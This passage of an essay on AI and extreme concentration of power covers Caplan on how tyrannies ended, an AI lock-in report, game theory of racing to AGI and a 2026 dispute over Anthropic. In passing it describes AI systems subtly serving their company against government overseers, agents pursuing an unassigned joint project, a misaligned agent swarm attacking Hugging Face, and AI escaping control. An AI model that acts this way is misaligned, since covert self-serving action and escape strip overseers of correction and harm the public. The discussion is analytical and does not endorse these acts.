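A company can also gain control over the government that supervises it. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines that the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the president drops the proposal. Apex's systems have been subtly serving Apex's interests, and nobody else has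 AI good enough to detect it. The scenario illustrates a weakness in any plan for the state to supervise a company while relying on that company's AI.

The Pentagon case shows how hard it is to keep companies and the executive in check at the same time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, calls the appeals court's decision troubling. It argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The group's members have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that expects to be excluded for refusing to help with mass surveillance is less likely to refuse.

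The Pentagon also had reason to worry, because a country at war cannot safely depend on a supplier that may object to how the army uses its product. Anthropic's veto was a check on the executive, but if no one else could have supplied comparable AI, it would also have given Anthropic the kind of power over the state that worries Cotra. Having several good suppliers helps limit both suppliers and leaders, because the state can replace a supplier that refuses, and a leader who wants something outrageous may need more than one to agree. The limit on leaders is weak if they need only one willing company, and OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon.

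Courts can restrain an executive without giving more power to companies, but they are slow. The 180 days that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude ran out on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the removal. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that a Pentagon official announced, a few days after Judge Lin's August ruling, that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The other designation was still in force, so this was not necessarily defiance, but a single ruling may change little when officials have a second law to use.

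History is more encouraging. Hadshar notes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature ones almost never have coups. She also points out that most powerful people would lose from an extreme concentration of power, which gives legislators, generals, rival executives and foreign governments a reason to resist it. But the historical record comes from a time when every ruler needed many people's help, so it is a less reliable guide to a government that AI could run.

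Much therefore depends on which part of the state holds the new powers. A legislature could ban the uses it fears, rather than leave the limits to company contracts or the executive's lawyers. It could require licences for the largest AI projects and let courts review each refusal. The inspectors Cotra wants could report to the legislature and the courts as well as to ministers. If a president could dismiss them at will and keep their findings secret, they would check companies but not the president.

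## Would such power last, and should anyone seek it first?

Stancliff says that whoever has the most computing power will win "forever", but the most brutal governments of the twentieth century mostly fell or softened within a few decades. The fourth premise, durability, depends on whether AI would remove whatever made them fall or soften.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that totalitarian governments try to remake human nature, and that they killed over 100 million civilians in the last century. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. If so, a ruler who wanted only obedience could be far less violent than Stalin and might last longer.

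Caplan posted the chapter's main points earlier, in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005). Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years, when Germany lost World War II. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature, or whether these endings were lucky accidents that a later ruler could learn to avoid.

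Both deaths set off fights over the succession. Stalin's colleagues arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, within four months and later had him shot. Mao's colleagues arrested his widow and her three closest allies within one month. The political scientist Joseph Torigian thinks these struggles were more about settling scores than about competing visions, though many accounts describe reformers winning an argument inside the party. The party survived in both countries, but the winners gave up much of what the dead leader had wanted.

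Dictatorships often seem to outlive their dictators. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. A ruler's death therefore protects better against one person's goals lasting for centuries than against dictatorship itself.

Seeing that the West was richer and freer wore down the later Soviet leaders. Force might still have saved the system, but Mikhail Gorbachev was "too squeamish for that", as Caplan writes in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a discussion of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. When hardliners tried force in 1991, the elite split and the coup failed.

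Caplan describes a dilemma for a totalitarian state that wants to last. It has to choose successors who believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it also has to let those successors learn from abroad or it will fall behind. What they learn weakens their belief. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

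Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere to go. North Korea is a warning that even a small state with rich neighbours can partly solve the problem of making its power last. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, largely by keeping its people from seeing the outside world. This isolation has left the country poor, but a ruler whose AI did the research and the work might avoid that poverty.

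### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

Lock-in means a state of affairs that nobody can reverse for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, relied on the idea when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He said he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

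Riedel then wrote such a report with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". It assumes that people can align AI with the goals they choose, and that the institution in charge begins with overwhelming economic and military power. The argument therefore starts from the situation that the first three premises lead to.

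The first step is to store the goals. A constitution or a scripture loses part of its meaning when the people who wrote it die, and later readers argue over the rest. A founder could instead store a digital mind that understands the goals, and later officials could ask it what the founder would have wanted in a new situation. Computers can copy such a mind exactly and repair damaged copies by comparing them with the others. Suppose there are nine copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year, and every year the majority corrects the rest. The goals are lost only if five copies fail in the same year:

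P(majority corrupted in one year) ≈ 126 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 1 in 80 million

Over a million years the risk would still be only about 1 per cent.

Next, the institution needs workers who pursue those goals. It could staff itself with AI systems, test them before giving them any authority, and restart them from the stored original before experience changed them much. Several copies could check each important decision. The systems would not grow old, so they would not need successors.

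Finally, the institution has to survive revolts, disasters and outside threats. If AI systems are also its police, soldiers and factory workers, people can't bring it down by striking or mutinying. It can keep copies of these systems in many places, so that no single earthquake or asteroid destroys them all. If no rival state is left, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see few remaining threats other than meeting an alien civilisation and, eventually, running out of usable energy.

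### What could break it

Even a small yearly risk of falling makes a regime unlikely to last indefinitely. If a regime has the same chance h of falling each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t. At 2 per cent a year, it has an even chance of lasting 34 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk has to be below one in a million, and no human institution has come close to that.

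The calculation for the nine copies assumes that they fail independently. A flaw in the original would be in all nine, so correcting copies to match the majority would preserve it. If a shared fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each year, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years, however many copies it kept.

Goals can also drift while the stored files remain intact. An institution must learn to deal with new science and new opponents, and learning changes the minds that do it. Restarting the workers often would limit this but would discard their experience. The stored mind could approve or reject what newer systems proposed, but it would depend on those systems to explain a world it had never seen. In OpenAI's July incident, hundreds of agents running on the company's models took up a joint project that nobody had given them, which is a reason to doubt that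 starting from approved copies is enough to prevent drift.

Division is another danger. Human rulers might keep shutting one another out, like Bostrom's conspirators. Identical copies of one mind would have less to quarrel about, but only if they all wanted the same state of the world. Copies of an egoist would be rivals, because each would want to rule for itself.

Unforeseen shocks are the hardest to assess because nobody can list them. A new kind of weapon might help rebels more than rulers, or an experiment might go wrong everywhere at once. A regime with superintelligent advisers would foresee more of these shocks than past regimes did and might recover better, but it would also have fewer independent critics to notice what the advisers missed.

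80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses that before lock-in became possible, a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. The organisation roughly estimates the risk of all these steps happening at below 1 per cent. Most of the difficulty lies in the early steps.

Once someone has an overwhelming lead, control over rivals and obedient AI, I find it quite plausible that their power would last for many decades or a few centuries, since AI could deal with most of what ended earlier tyrannies. The claim that it could last millions of years relies on engineering that nobody has tried. That claim matters to anyone who cares about the very distant future, but people living under such a ruler would get little comfort from knowing that the regime would end centuries later.

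### The case for getting there first

If such power might last, it matters who gets it. *A Philosophy of Computational Absolutism* ends with the hope that "the good side gets there first", although a few lines earlier Stancliff complains that the powers of good are "nowhere in sight". Others have turned this hope into an argument that a well-meaning actor should try to dominate.

One version starts from the danger of having nobody in charge. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). None so far has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If a million people can make such a weapon, and each has a one in a million chance of using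 it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them uses it that year is 63 per cent.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, no one can make states cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He examines two general remedies, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. To show how far the policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of a forbidden weapon.

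He does not recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that a surveillance system could create a lasting tyranny. His argument doesn't require a single unchecked ruler, since an accountable world federation, or a few great powers enforcing a treaty, could also police a dangerous technology. A would-be ruler can use his argument as an excuse only if there is no time to set up either the federation or the treaty.

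The other version is that if superintelligence will let somebody rule the world, a democracy has an obvious reason to want the ruler not to be a dictator. Bertrand Russell reasoned similarly about the monopoly on atomic weapons. This argument is strongest if one accepts Stancliff's claim that unchecked power *will* arise. If it only could arise, trying to get it first may create the danger that the attempt was meant to prevent.

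### How much slowing down can a democracy afford?

Dario Amodei (2026) now combines the fear of an authoritarian winner with a call to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents can do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

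His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing unilaterally. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Until the third step works, Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects pulled ahead, he writes, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that even this limited slowdown is too much.

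In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but calls the step from a Chinese lead to domination "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries may lead in benchmark scores, hacking, robotics and factory automation, and a drone needs minerals, motors, a factory and trained soldiers as well as AI. Bauschard asks which capability gives the advantage, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it would outlast the next model release. He adds that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that AI will remain an obedient tool of the state.

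I think Bauschard is right about domination, since better drones would not eliminate the missile submarines of the United States, Britain or France. But a Chinese lead well short of domination could still do serious harm, for instance to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. That is reason enough for democracies to want capable defences, but it isn't a reason to seek the power that Amodei fears in Chinese hands. Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard worries that China might act before an American lead became overwhelming.

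The lead may also be larger than a comparison of models suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. With so many more AI researchers and workers, the United States could slow down and still catch up if it had to. Parrack considers objections to this, including that export controls might fail and that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. In the second case, if five American rivals shared their country's chips equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project (9 ÷ 5).

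### What a good ruler could not fix

Even if a democracy or an unusually decent company won such power first, on Pettit's account everyone else would still be dominated, however kind the ruler was. Someone who thinks only results matter may not care about the domination itself, but should still worry about the results.

Nobody can verify a contender's intentions beforehand, because a would-be tyrant can make the same promises as a reformer and neither has yet held the power that would show the difference. Competition may also favour contenders with bad intentions. Suppose half of the contenders mean well, but the others are twice as likely to win because they cut corners on safety and break agreements. The chance that the winner means well is then one in three. Stronger institutions can improve these odds by monitoring the contenders, but only until one of them can refuse inspection.

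Intentions can also change after victory. In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre asked the French National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. Three years later he was the most powerful member of the committee that directed the Terror. George Washington, by contrast, gave up command of his army in 1783 and left the presidency after two terms. These examples do not show that power corrupts everyone, but Washington never held unchecked power. He had to work with Congress and the states, which controlled the money. An unchecked ruler would also hear less criticism and more flattery, which can change someone's judgement without making them cruel.

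Even a ruler who stayed kind would make mistakes, and nobody could correct them. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin observe in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that many dictatorships end in disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's on Kuwait. The leader miscalculates, and better-informed subordinates cannot stop it. Those disasters helped end the regimes, but a ruler of the whole world could survive a blunder of the same size and repeat it.

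Moral mistakes may be worse, because the people who make them don't notice. If a well-meaning parliament in 1750 could have locked in its values, it would probably have preserved slavery and kept women from voting, and believed it was doing right. A careful ruler could lock in very little, perhaps only a rule that later generations may revise everything else, or could promise to hand power to an elected assembly once the danger had passed. Both are better than permanent personal rule. But someone has to enforce the rule or carry out the handover, and until then everyone is relying on the same promise, which they can't verify.

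These objections are somewhat weaker if the alternative is a worse ruler. A person who is certain that somebody will gain unchecked power can accept all of them and still prefer the kinder candidate. Whether to race then depends on how racing affects the other possible outcomes.

### When racing is the better choice

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine that decision in terms of national self-interest. They define racing as acting mainly to get AGI sooner than others do. For much of the paper, they grant their opponents' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets it, and that rivals are racing too.

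They express the argument as a game between two countries and change the payoffs as they add considerations. The table shows your country's payoffs, and the rival's mirror them.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| In addition, a slight lead is not decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
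| In addition, cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever your rival does, you do better by racing (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0). The same is true for your rival, so you both race and get 2 each when you could each have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control, preventive war and misuse by the winner. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each level of capability before the next arrives. Governments can't speed up lawmaking and treaty negotiations to match. The lower payoff makes the race worse for both sides but doesn't change either side's best choice, since 1 is still better than 0.

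In the third row, winning alone is worth less. They suggest that AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but that a rival at level 29 could still defend itself. Spies can steal the leading model and saboteurs can delay it. An intelligence explosion might open a bigger gap, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct in the strict sense, because you get 3 whether or not you race if your rival holds back. But racing never leaves you worse off in this row, and it leaves you better off if your rival races, so a nervous government would still race.

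The choice changes in the fourth row. Now your best reply is to hold back if your rival does and to race if your rival races, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt. If x is the chance that your rival will hold back, holding back is better for you when:

5x > 3x + 1(1 − x), so x > 1/3

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the one-third figure is just an illustration. It still shows why inspections matter so much. A treaty that made each side even moderately confident in the other could stop both from racing.

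In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that human extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival. If a race between the two countries were worth −1 instead of 1, holding back would be best in the fourth row whatever the rival did. But the second row would become a game of chicken, in which each side wants to look too committed to stop so that the other gives way. A high risk of catastrophe therefore discourages racing most reliably when cooperation is also worth having.

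Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what, ascenario they consider unrealistic. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving their models away. Moonshot was still publishing its models' weights in late 2026, which would be odd if China were trying to win at all costs. But AI progress has sped up since 2025, and believing that the other side is racing can be enough to start a race.

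In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list seven things the United States would have to do for a bid for dominance to succeed: keep its lead, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would have about a 21 per cent chance. They rate the plan's risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in as high.

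The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They prefer building the means for an international halt, but rate even that as carrying a medium risk of harmful lock-in. An authority that can shut down AI projects anywhere has a good deal of power, so a halt also needs courts and voters to watch whoever enforces it.

### The dispute over Anthropic

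Anthropic has had to defend its own version of this reasoning. On 18 November 2026 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

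Anthropic's chief executive defended the company the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says its "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and pressing competitors to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He concedes that this works better when the company is at the front of the field, and that being there speeds up the whole field. He proposes laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.

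The same essay calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His position is therefore more cautious than the one his critics describe, but he still accepts the premise that makes racing attractive, that someone else must build AI before authoritarian states do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

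In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting the industry police itself, and to giving Amodei in particular so much power. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A company in that position may be sincere and still benefit from rules that preserve its lead.

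Amodei's commitments are easier to test than his motives. Embedded evaluators can report whether Anthropic slows down when its safety work falls behind, particularly if a rival is catching up and slowing would mean losing the lead. But they can't make it stop, because under the present arrangement the company building the AI decides whether it has become too dangerous to build.
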